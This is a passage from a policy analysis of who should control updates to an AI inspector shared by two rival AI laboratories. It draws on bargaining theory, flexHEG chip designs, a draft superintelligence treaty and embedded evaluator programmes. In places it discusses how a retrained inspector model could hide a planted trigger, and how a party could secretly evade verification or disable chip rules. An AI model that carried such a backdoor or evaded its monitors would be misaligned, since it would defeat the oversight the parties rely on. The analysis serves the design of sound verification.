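Suppose that B's loss is x² + d, where x is the position of the version in use and d is the accumulated harm from ageing. The inspector starts at B's favourite, 0, and ageing costs B 0.04 each quarter. After one quarter, refusing an update would cost B 0.04, the same as accepting a repaired version at 0.2, because 0.2² = 0.04. The contractor therefore offers that version. The next quarter it can go a little further, and after n quarters the inspector is at

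x = √(0.04n), up to a maximum of 1.

The inspector reaches 0.4 after one year, 0.8 after four years, and the value the contractor prefers after a little more than six. Each version B signs along the way is at least as good for B as refusing.

Holding out doesn't help B in this example. If it refuses every update for four years, it will lose 0.64 through ageing and then accept a version at 0.8, the same one it would have reached by signing every quarter. Callander and Martin show that with this kind of loss, a voter who looks ahead does no better than one who considers only the present. The voter could threaten to refuse forever, but the drafter knows that the voter will eventually give in as the old version gets worse.

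The veto weakens in this way only if ageing harms the party that holds the veto. Callander and Martin contrast decay, which hurts everyone, with changes that help one side. When inflation reduces the real value of a minimum wage, employers gain, so their representatives have no reason to agree to an increase. An inspector can age in both ways. If B is honest and its new log format confuses the old version, B gets more false alarms each month it refuses the update, but if B has found a loophole, it benefits from the delay. Keeping the old version therefore puts more pressure to sign on an honest laboratory than on one that is cheating.

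B may gain an advantage by being first to notice that the inspector is ageing. In Callander and Martin's model, a drafter who doesn't know how badly the current policy is working asks for less, and the better-informed voter sometimes still refuses. Slow decay then lasts longer than a sudden crisis, which brings quick agreement. B can test the inspector on its own files every week, so it may notice a rise in false alarms before the contractor does.

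A better protection is to stop the fallback from getting worse. Callander and Martin mention US Social Security pensions, which rise automatically with prices, but concede that few kinds of change are so easy to measure. They also suggest letting officials repair a decayed policy without new legislation. Such repairs would take away the drafter's leverage, so the drafter has a reason to oppose allowing them.

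A and B could allow such repairs if they can define them. For example, if B's new log format confuses the model, an agreed program could rewrite last year's files in that format. The contractor could then install a retrained version without further consent, provided it gives the same verdicts on the rewritten files as the old version gave on the originals. This test can miss a planted trigger, so the experts would still have to examine the retrained model's file. But B would no longer have to accept a higher false alarm rate in exchange for having its logs read correctly.

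### Sharing the right to draft

The agreement could give B the right to draft the next version if B rejects the contractor's. In Callander and Martin's 2025 model, a refusal transfers the drafting role because voters blame the party in power for unsolved problems. The drafter then often makes concessions to keep its role. It still gains when the decay is large, since the other side badly wants a repair, but loses a little when the decay is small.

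Agreement can also fail in this model, because a party that already likes the current version may refuse a small repair, even a favourable one, to get the drafting role. A and B have no voters to punish anyone, but a clause in their agreement could have the same effect. Each party would then need people who can retrain the inspector, or its turn to draft would be of little use.

Taking turns also gives drafters a reason to think ahead, because the version adopted now stays in force if the parties can't agree on the next one. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, find that a drafter sometimes takes less than it could get, depending on whether those who will later propose and veto changes are likely to agree.

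Models of larger groups differ on how much a permanent drafter can get. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) find that a drafter who can make one proposal after another gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even if the voters foresee its strategy. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2008) also let the drafter reopen decisions, but find that members of a majority without drafting power may protect one another's benefits, which limits what the drafter can take. Both papers model legislatures, so they would suit an inspector shared by a dozen states better than one shared by A and B.

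### Leaving, copying and running rival inspectors

B can refuse an update more easily if it has an alternative to accepting it. It could leave the agreement, but it would risk looking guilty. Other options let it keep inspecting and being inspected without accepting the disputed version.

Each laboratory could run its own inspector on both sets of logs. A would then update its inspector without asking B to approve the new verdicts. B would still have to certify every version, because A's software would read B's logs and might leak them. B could use that check to delay an update it disliked for other reasons.

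Two inspectors will sometimes disagree. If several inspectors like the one in the earlier example, with an alarm level of 3, make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how the agreement combines them:

| Rule for a "violation" | False alarms per 100,000 compliant files | Violations missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 135 | 16 |
| Two inspectors, either can report | 270 | 3 |
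| Two inspectors, both must report | 0.2 | 29 |
| Three inspectors, any two must report | 0.5 | 7 |

Two inspectors give conflicting verdicts on about 27 of every 100 violations and on 270 of every 100,000 compliant files. If nearly all files are compliant, most conflicts will be false alarms, and the accused laboratory can always point to the inspector that cleared it. Letting either inspector report a violation also lets each laboratory tighten the rules for the other, as rival browser lists tighten the rules for certificate authorities.

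Capturing one inspector is less useful when three inspectors decide by majority vote. If someone alters one so that it always reports a violation by B, B is found in violation whenever either of the other two raises an alarm, which happens for 270 compliant files in 100,000. That is twice the rate of a single honest inspector, but a captured inspector working alone could accuse B every time. If the altered inspector always clears B instead, the other two must both report a violation, and the panel misses 29 violations in 100.

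Voting among three inspectors triples the work of updating and examining them, and the laboratories must find someone neutral to run the third. The inspectors' errors won't be fully independent. If all three are built from the same public model or trained on the same sample logs, they may all misjudge the same unusual log.

The laboratories could also have a right to copy the last agreed version and keep developing it without the contractor. They already have the model, but they would need the training data, the build tools and a team that knows how to use them. If A and B use the right together, they can replace the contractor, which gives it less control over later proposals. If only one of them uses it, the two versions will diverge. After a year, B's copy may clear a file that A's copy flags, and neither laboratory will have reason to accept the other's result.

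### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the parties to renew their consent. It also makes it easier for a dissatisfied laboratory to leave, since declining to renew on a scheduled date looks less like an admission of wrongdoing than leaving after an accusation does.

But an expiry date can strengthen the drafter. In the 1970s Congress considered a bill that would have ended federal programmes unless Congress reauthorised them at least every five years, with a review that started from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might increase the agencies' power. If most members of Congress can't accept the end of a programme, the agency can ask for more money at each renewal. They thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better in important areas.

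Suppose that B has an inspector at 0.2, and that having none would be as bad for B as a version at 0.8. If the inspector expires, the contractor can offer to renew it only at 0.8. Without an expiry date, B could have kept 0.2 for as long as the old version worked. A deadline favours whichever side minds missing it less, so recurring deadlines can also help the party that is not in charge. Callander and Martin (2025) cite research on American disputes over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, in which policy several times moved towards the opposition.

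A and B could put an expiry date on the contractor's appointment instead of on the inspector. If they didn't both renew the appointment after two years, the contractor would lose its job and the last agreed version of the inspector would keep running. The contractor would then have the most to lose from a failure to agree, provided that A and B had a replacement contractor ready.

### Staff with power of their own

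Whether A and B could really dismiss the contractor is related to an older dispute about international organisations. Barnett and Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that the staff of these bodies gain power that no state gave them. Part of this power comes from expertise, and part from following impersonal rules, which makes people willing to obey. Staff also gain authority from appearing neutral, because they seem to be only applying rules.

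The article's evidence comes from case studies. Officials at the UN refugee agency influence who counts as a refugee, and their decisions can mean life or death. The World Bank had far more influence on development policy than its share of the money would suggest, because it employed so many of the leading experts. The contractor that decides whether two linked training runs count as one has a similar but smaller power. Barnett and Finnemore also point out that an organisation that reduces secrecy among states can create a new gap in knowledge between the states and itself. A and B would each learn from the inspector whether the other keeps to the limit, but the contractor would know best why the inspector reached its verdicts.

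According to delegation theory, states can keep such bodies under control. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the grantor can take back. States screen the staff they appoint, monitor their work and punish misconduct, and the contract sets how much discretion the staff have. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that international bodies are not inherently harder to control than domestic ones, though some bodies are easier to control than others.

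One of their examples is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. The inspectors could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little independence because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. This supports the claim that states can control their staff, but it would not reassure B. B most fears control by the strongest party, and one powerful state can use the tools the theory describes just as well as all the states together can.

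Barnett and Finnemore object that delegation theory has to assume what the staff want. Theorists often assume that staff want bigger budgets and wider responsibilities, yet many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations. A simple version of the theory also predicts that states give less freedom to officials who disagree with them, but *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that officials who help to design new organisations gain freedom even when they openly oppose what states want. The paper still explains this with a form of delegation theory, so the finding corrects the theory more than it refutes it. If A and B hired an existing institute to run their inspector, they should expect it to help write the terms of its own appointment.

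The IAEA and NIST cases suggest when each view is right. Governments could reject the Secretariat's findings because they kept the vote on consequences, whereas NIST's right to refuse Dual EC was of little use without its own experts. By Hawkins and colleagues' definition, A and B would be delegating only if they could take the authority back. If nobody else can retrain the model, A and B may have the legal right to dismiss the contractor but no practical way to do it.

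There is also a case for a strong central updater that the parties can't block but that must publish what it does and answer for it. Browser makers responded to eMudhra's weak keys in hours or days, while the OPCW's members took more than 11 years to approve duct tape. Romer and Rosenthal note that a process with one drafter always produces a decision, while open competition between proposals may not. They also show that most voters can be better off if officials may raise some money without a vote, because the outcome if a proposal fails is then less bad.

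Their result supports a limited power better than a general one, since voters gain only because they can still reject larger demands. The browser makers' record depends partly on people being able to switch browsers and outside researchers being able to examine the bad keys. Outsiders can't examine the files behind a wrongful "violation", so publishing every change would protect B much less than it protects browser users.

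## What current AI verification plans say about who updates the inspector

Plans for verifying AI agreements mostly cover what to monitor, and few cover who could change the monitoring later. Two have detailed update rules. In one, a design for AI chips, every major state could veto a change. In the other, a draft treaty, an international agency could make most changes after a majority vote.

### Chips that accept only jointly signed rules

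Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed addition to AI chips. An extra processor would monitor what a chip computes and check it against a set of rules. Depending on the agreement, the processor would report the result or stop the chip. A sealed enclosure would protect it from tampering. A flexHEG that only counts operations would be much simpler than A and B's inspector, but rivals would depend on it in the same way.

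*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which the processor would hold a list of n public keys and install an update only if at least k of the key owners had signed it. The value of k could depend on the type of change. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might require fewer signatures.

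The easier route would be risky for A and B because the alarm level is a setting of this kind, and lowering it slightly can multiply false alarms.

An update could also change the list of keys or the value of k. Someone who gathered enough signatures once could use them to remove everyone else from the list, gaining permanent control where they might otherwise have had it for only one version. A and B could prevent this by requiring every signature for a change to the list, even if other changes need fewer.

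Signing an update doesn't make anyone install it. If the chips only report what they do, this hardly matters, because each report shows which version produced it. If the chips are meant to enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest a licence that each chip must renew periodically and that specifies the oldest version it may run. A chip with a three-month licence could still run an old version without the new rule for up to three months. In that time, the laboratory in the earlier example, with its 20,000 chips, could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, more than half of A and B's limit.

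Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a specific version of this for an agreement between states:

- Every approver must sign each change. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each device. Smaller states could share an approver's seat.
- Each version expires after a period written into it, for example three months, and the chip then locks until it receives a valid version.
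- If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

They prefer unanimity to voting because a group with enough votes could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They say a state can protect itself under a k-of-n rule with n − k votes, but it needs n − k + 1. They also accept that unanimity lets the most risk-tolerant approver limit how strict the rules can be, and that each extra approver slows agreement.

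### Extending an old version

The majority rule for extensions doesn't work for A and B, because a majority of two is both of them. If both must sign an extension, either can lock every chip by refusing. If one signature is enough, B can sign a stricter version in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie discuss this kind of double-dealing and offer several partial remedies. Chips could report which version they are running, but B might claim that some chips were lost in transit. The approvers could also keep their signing keys inside devices that refuse to sign two conflicting versions. How such devices would work needs more research.

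Expiry creates a worse danger, because a state that had secretly disabled the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything, locking everyone else's chips while its own kept running. It could also block an update to fix the weakness it was exploiting. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure might make binding rules unacceptable to major states.

Partly for this reason, they expect agreements that only verify compliance to be more stable than agreements that build the rules into chips. A state that catches its rival cheating under a verification agreement can stop complying at once. If the rules were built into chips, it would first have to unlock its own chips while its rival pulled further ahead. An agreement that uses a shared inspector, like A and B's, is the more stable kind as long as the inspector's verdicts don't switch anything off.

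An expired chip could fall back to a baseline instead of locking. The baseline would be a permanent set of rules that allows small computations and forbids large ones. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later update could take the permitted uses away. But nobody could repair a fault in the baseline without the users' cooperation. Anyone who found such a fault could make every chip fall back to the faulty rules just by preventing agreement on the next version.

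### How the chip design protects sovereignty

The veto is a state's main protection against rules that others write for it. Aarne and Petrie add limits on what the system could do to a country. They would put flexHEGs only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices. If chips needed operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling anyone's chips would require all of those states to agree. A government could also refuse a verification request that it considered illegal, though others would presumably draw conclusions from the refusal.

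Leaving the agreement would be slow. A state with its own chip industry could go back to making ordinary chips, which would give the others time to react. A state without one would depend on its existing stock. Aarne and Petrie mention that governments could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. That would make the agreement harder to break, but it would also remove the last way for a state to leave independently.

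They also consider long-term promises that such rules might make credible, for example a guarantee by the leading AI power to respect other states' sovereignty. They call these ideas relatively radical and speculative. They expect leading states to prefer a sovereignty guarantee to one that preserved the balance of power, which would require those states to give up more.

### An agency that writes its own methods

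*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligent AI. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that such AI would kill everyone. The draft emphasizes that it was not written by policymakers and that many of its numbers are guesses, but it covers how to change the rules in more detail than most proposals do.

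The treaty would create an agency with three parts. All member states would sit in a Conference. A 15-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work, including checking how data centres use their chips.

The Secretariat would propose changes to technical definitions and inspection methods. The Council would first try to reach consensus, and if it hadn't after 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of the members present and voting. The permanent members would have no veto, and since ten members make a quorum, six votes could change the rules for every member state.

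The Director-General could make some urgent changes alone, including changes to the computing limits, if waiting would create a security risk. These would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The draft has no clause against reissuing the same change on day 31, although the Council could dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds vote.

Such a change could make a training run illegal partway through, even if the laboratory did nothing differently. The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires states to halt any they discover, with no exception for runs that were legal when they started.

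One of the Secretariat's divisions would also have formal authority to interpret the categories of forbidden research and would propose changes to them. By contrast, states have argued since 2012 about how far the IAEA's Secretariat may reinterpret their agreements. Writing this authority into the treaty would make it harder to dispute but would not reduce it.

The draft sets looser rules for tests on AI models. The agency would determine its own methods and "may" update them, and the draft does not mention a vote. The results would help decide whether to change the computing limits, so whoever designed the tests would also influence the limits. The agency might tell officials from member states which tests it had run and give them a summary of the results, but the draft requires neither.

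Amending the treaty itself would be much harder, since any single state could block it. It therefore matters whether a change counts as an amendment or a technical adjustment. The Council and Secretariat can change definitions and methods, but not the purposes of the articles, and the draft does not name anyone to decide which kind of change is being made. A dispute could go to the Executive Council, which would be judging the limits of its own power.

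If the agency concluded that its methods could not show what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A and B could benefit from a similar rule, because if their chips had to stop whenever the inspector did, even a laboratory that wanted to exceed the limit would have a reason to settle. Human inspectors can also check that a data centre is off much more easily than they can check what it is computing. But the agency would decide when its own methods were inadequate, so the Secretariat could shut down a state's data centres by withholding an update.

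A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. Other states could still act against it afterwards, including with military force, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

### Plans that leave the update rule open

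Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could test each other's models inside secure hardware that runs only code both have approved. Under that rule, any change to the code would need both countries' approval, but their executive summary has no procedure for obtaining it or for handling a refusal. Where technology is missing, they usually propose more physical access, such as inspectors who visit data centres and count the chips. Such access could also serve as a fallback during a dispute over an update.

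Scher and Thiergart also suggest that governments could design AI systems to refuse tasks that would violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Someone would have to update the systems whenever the agreements changed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification can centralise information and power. As one guardrail, it suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action by a device that can both monitor and restrict chips. The summary doesn't extend this requirement to updates. A and B would need it to cover updates too, because an update can determine which actions the device classifies as necessary.

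The report's larger contribution is redundancy. It describes six ways to verify compliance: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle work without the others, so a whistleblower could still expose someone who had taken control of the software behind one device. However, redundancy protects better against false clearances than against false accusations, because one employee can reveal a hidden training run but no number of employees can prove that there wasn't one.

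Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines the United States and China declaring their large training runs to a technical secretariat that they govern jointly. The two governments would define serious breaches and their consequences in advance. Daley expects the secretariat to monitor different things as the technology changes, and asks when better training methods would make a computing limit obsolete. He does not propose a rule for who would decide.

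Daley's account of nuclear test-ban talks suggests why the choice would be political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present political objections as engineering requirements. They could therefore demand a better inspector to delay an agreement, and a party to the agreement could refuse to update the inspector to hide a violation.

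Daley's remedies deal more with evidence than with votes. Under these proposals, the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collect, keep and disclose. Experts from both sides should test the system against threats agreed in advance and publish how uncertain the results are. If A and B did this, they could at least argue over an update from the same test results.

The three-layer design that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose has a similar but more sensitive gap. A global network would watch signs such as power use and chip exports, and inspectors would visit sites where something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation. Whoever sets the alarm level for these inspections decides which states receive them, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating it among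 the work still to do.

In the table below, "open" means that the article, or the summary of the longer reports, sets no rule.

| Plan | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who can see it | If the parties disagree | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG chips | Open | All approvers, mostly major states | Everyone, if the design is open source | A majority extends the old version; otherwise chips lock or fall back to a baseline | Slow, by making ordinary chips again |
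| Draft treaty | The Secretariat | A Council majority, or the Director-General for 30 days | The Council; for model tests, other states may get only a summary | The old rule stays | 12 months' notice and the loss of AI chips |
| Survey of verification mechanisms | Open | Both sides, for code in secure hardware | Both sides | Open, though physical inspections could continue | Open |
| Six-layer report | Open | Several parties, for enforcement actions only | Both sides vet the devices | Open, though the other layers could continue | Open |
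| Jointly governed secretariat | Open | Open | The inspected party can audit how monitors handle its data | Open | Open |
| Uppsala's three layers | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Governments already suspect each other of controlling hardware through the companies that make it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip company Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits on China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

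Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer then argued publicly against adding a kill switch, because hackers could use it too. The regulator did not publish technical evidence. China was also encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a commercial reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's.

Nvidia's denial concerned the chips as they were, but an update can change a chip after its sale. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with a protection called secure boot run only firmware (built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. They think it may be possible to write new firmware that makes existing chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that a chip has no kill switch and still be the only company able to add one. The owner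 would normally have to install the new firmware, but owners install firmware to fix faults and usually can't read it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest building trust into the hardware by having each bloc make one of two processors that must agree before the chip runs. The blocs could also make the protective enclosures for each other's chips. But they advise against letting one bloc make the processor that governs the other's chips, since a hidden flaw in the licence system could let that bloc restrict the other's chips. China complained about almost exactly this kind of power. For a jointly designed processor, Aarne and Petrie recommend that the designers justify every choice in detail, and cite Dual EC as a reason.

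### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. This is a working example of outsiders reading an AI developer's private records and reporting on them, but the evaluators are not a shared inspector because each works under an agreement with the company it examines.

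Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

The first conflict was over who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while new ones need its approval to publish. OpenAI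 said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

Ten days later Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers, including METR in the top one, can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which evaluators may publicly question without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that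 METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, under terms that let the company decide most of the scope. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may examine only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes.

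Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A and B would need this kind of outside check on a test set, though Transluce only advises OpenAI and has no vote on what the company changes.

Critics found the terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)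 welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one man's account of the atmosphere among staff (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

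The evaluators can mostly choose and change their own tests, but the company chooses the evaluators, and OpenAI also limits what they test and when. In the formula for a verdict, the company controls x. These evaluators have too little power over the company, whereas A and B fear an inspector with too much power over them. A company can't rewrite a test it dislikes, but it can replace the whole inspector by declining to renew a six-week or four-month agreement.

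Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute the developer's safety claims. Publishing the claims would fix the criteria in advance and let readers see if a developer changed them. But the developer would still write the claims and could avoid a difficult test by claiming less.

### Accords, registers and regulators

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, major AI companies voluntarily promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The companies choose who examines them, and CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the auditors, what access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI counts its four assessments towards the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In practice, each company and its evaluator can change the criteria by changing their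 contract.

A register of auditors would regulate the people who do the testing. A bill introduced in California in 2025 provided for AI auditors to register with a state agency that would also accept reports of misconduct. Such a register could exclude a dishonest auditor, but whoever wrote the audit standard would still control the criteria.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much more power. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It also sets the detailed arrangements for these evaluations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can change that number unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Companies have no veto, but they can challenge the Commission's decisions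 in court or leave the system by giving up the European market.

The AI incident-reporting channel that the United States and China agreed on in September involves no tests, so there are no criteria to change. The two governments could still use it to notify each other of updates to a future inspector.

### Comparing the plans with the four conditions

Control over updates gives most power when verdicts have near-automatic consequences, changes are hard to see, one body controls them and leaving is costly.

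| Arrangement | Automatic consequences | Hidden changes | One body in control | Costly exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG chips with binding rules | Yes, the chip stops | No, if experts can read the rules | No, every approver signs | Yes |
| Draft treaty | Partly, since the agency can have chips switched off | Partly, since states may see little of the model tests | Largely, through the Secretariat and Council | Yes, very |
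| Evaluators inside companies | No | Partly, since redactions can hide evidence from the public | No | No, for the company |
| EU evaluations | No, a company can go to court | Partly | Largely, though others can object | Yes, for companies that sell there |

The chip design looks safe because every approver must sign a change and experts can read the program that contains the rules. If A and B used a language model instead, changes would be hard to see, and every approver could sign a retrained version without noticing a trigger in it. Only the requirement for every signature would still protect the parties, as long as the approvers didn't all rely on the same contractor's advice.

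The draft treaty comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its drafters would probably accept this, because they believe that a single superintelligent system anywhere could kill everyone, so a state able to veto a tighter limit could endanger all the others. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or slower to develop has good reason to prefer the veto. Either way, the treaty could be less dangerous and still serve its purpose almost as well. It could require the agency to disclose its test methods to every member and bar the Director-General from repeating an emergency change that the Council had not approved.

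The greatest gap in these plans concerns who prepares an update. The chip design has careful rules for signatures but does not assign anyone to write the next version, while the treaty gives that job to the Secretariat alone. None of the plans gives an inspected party the right to propose a rival version, and a party that can only accept or refuse may have to sign one it dislikes. The plans also do not cover who would choose the examples for retraining an AI inspector. A and B would have to write these rules themselves. Daley's proposal for joint tests in short cycles would let their experts practise approving and rejecting trial updates before the agreement took effect, when a wrong verdict would do no harm.
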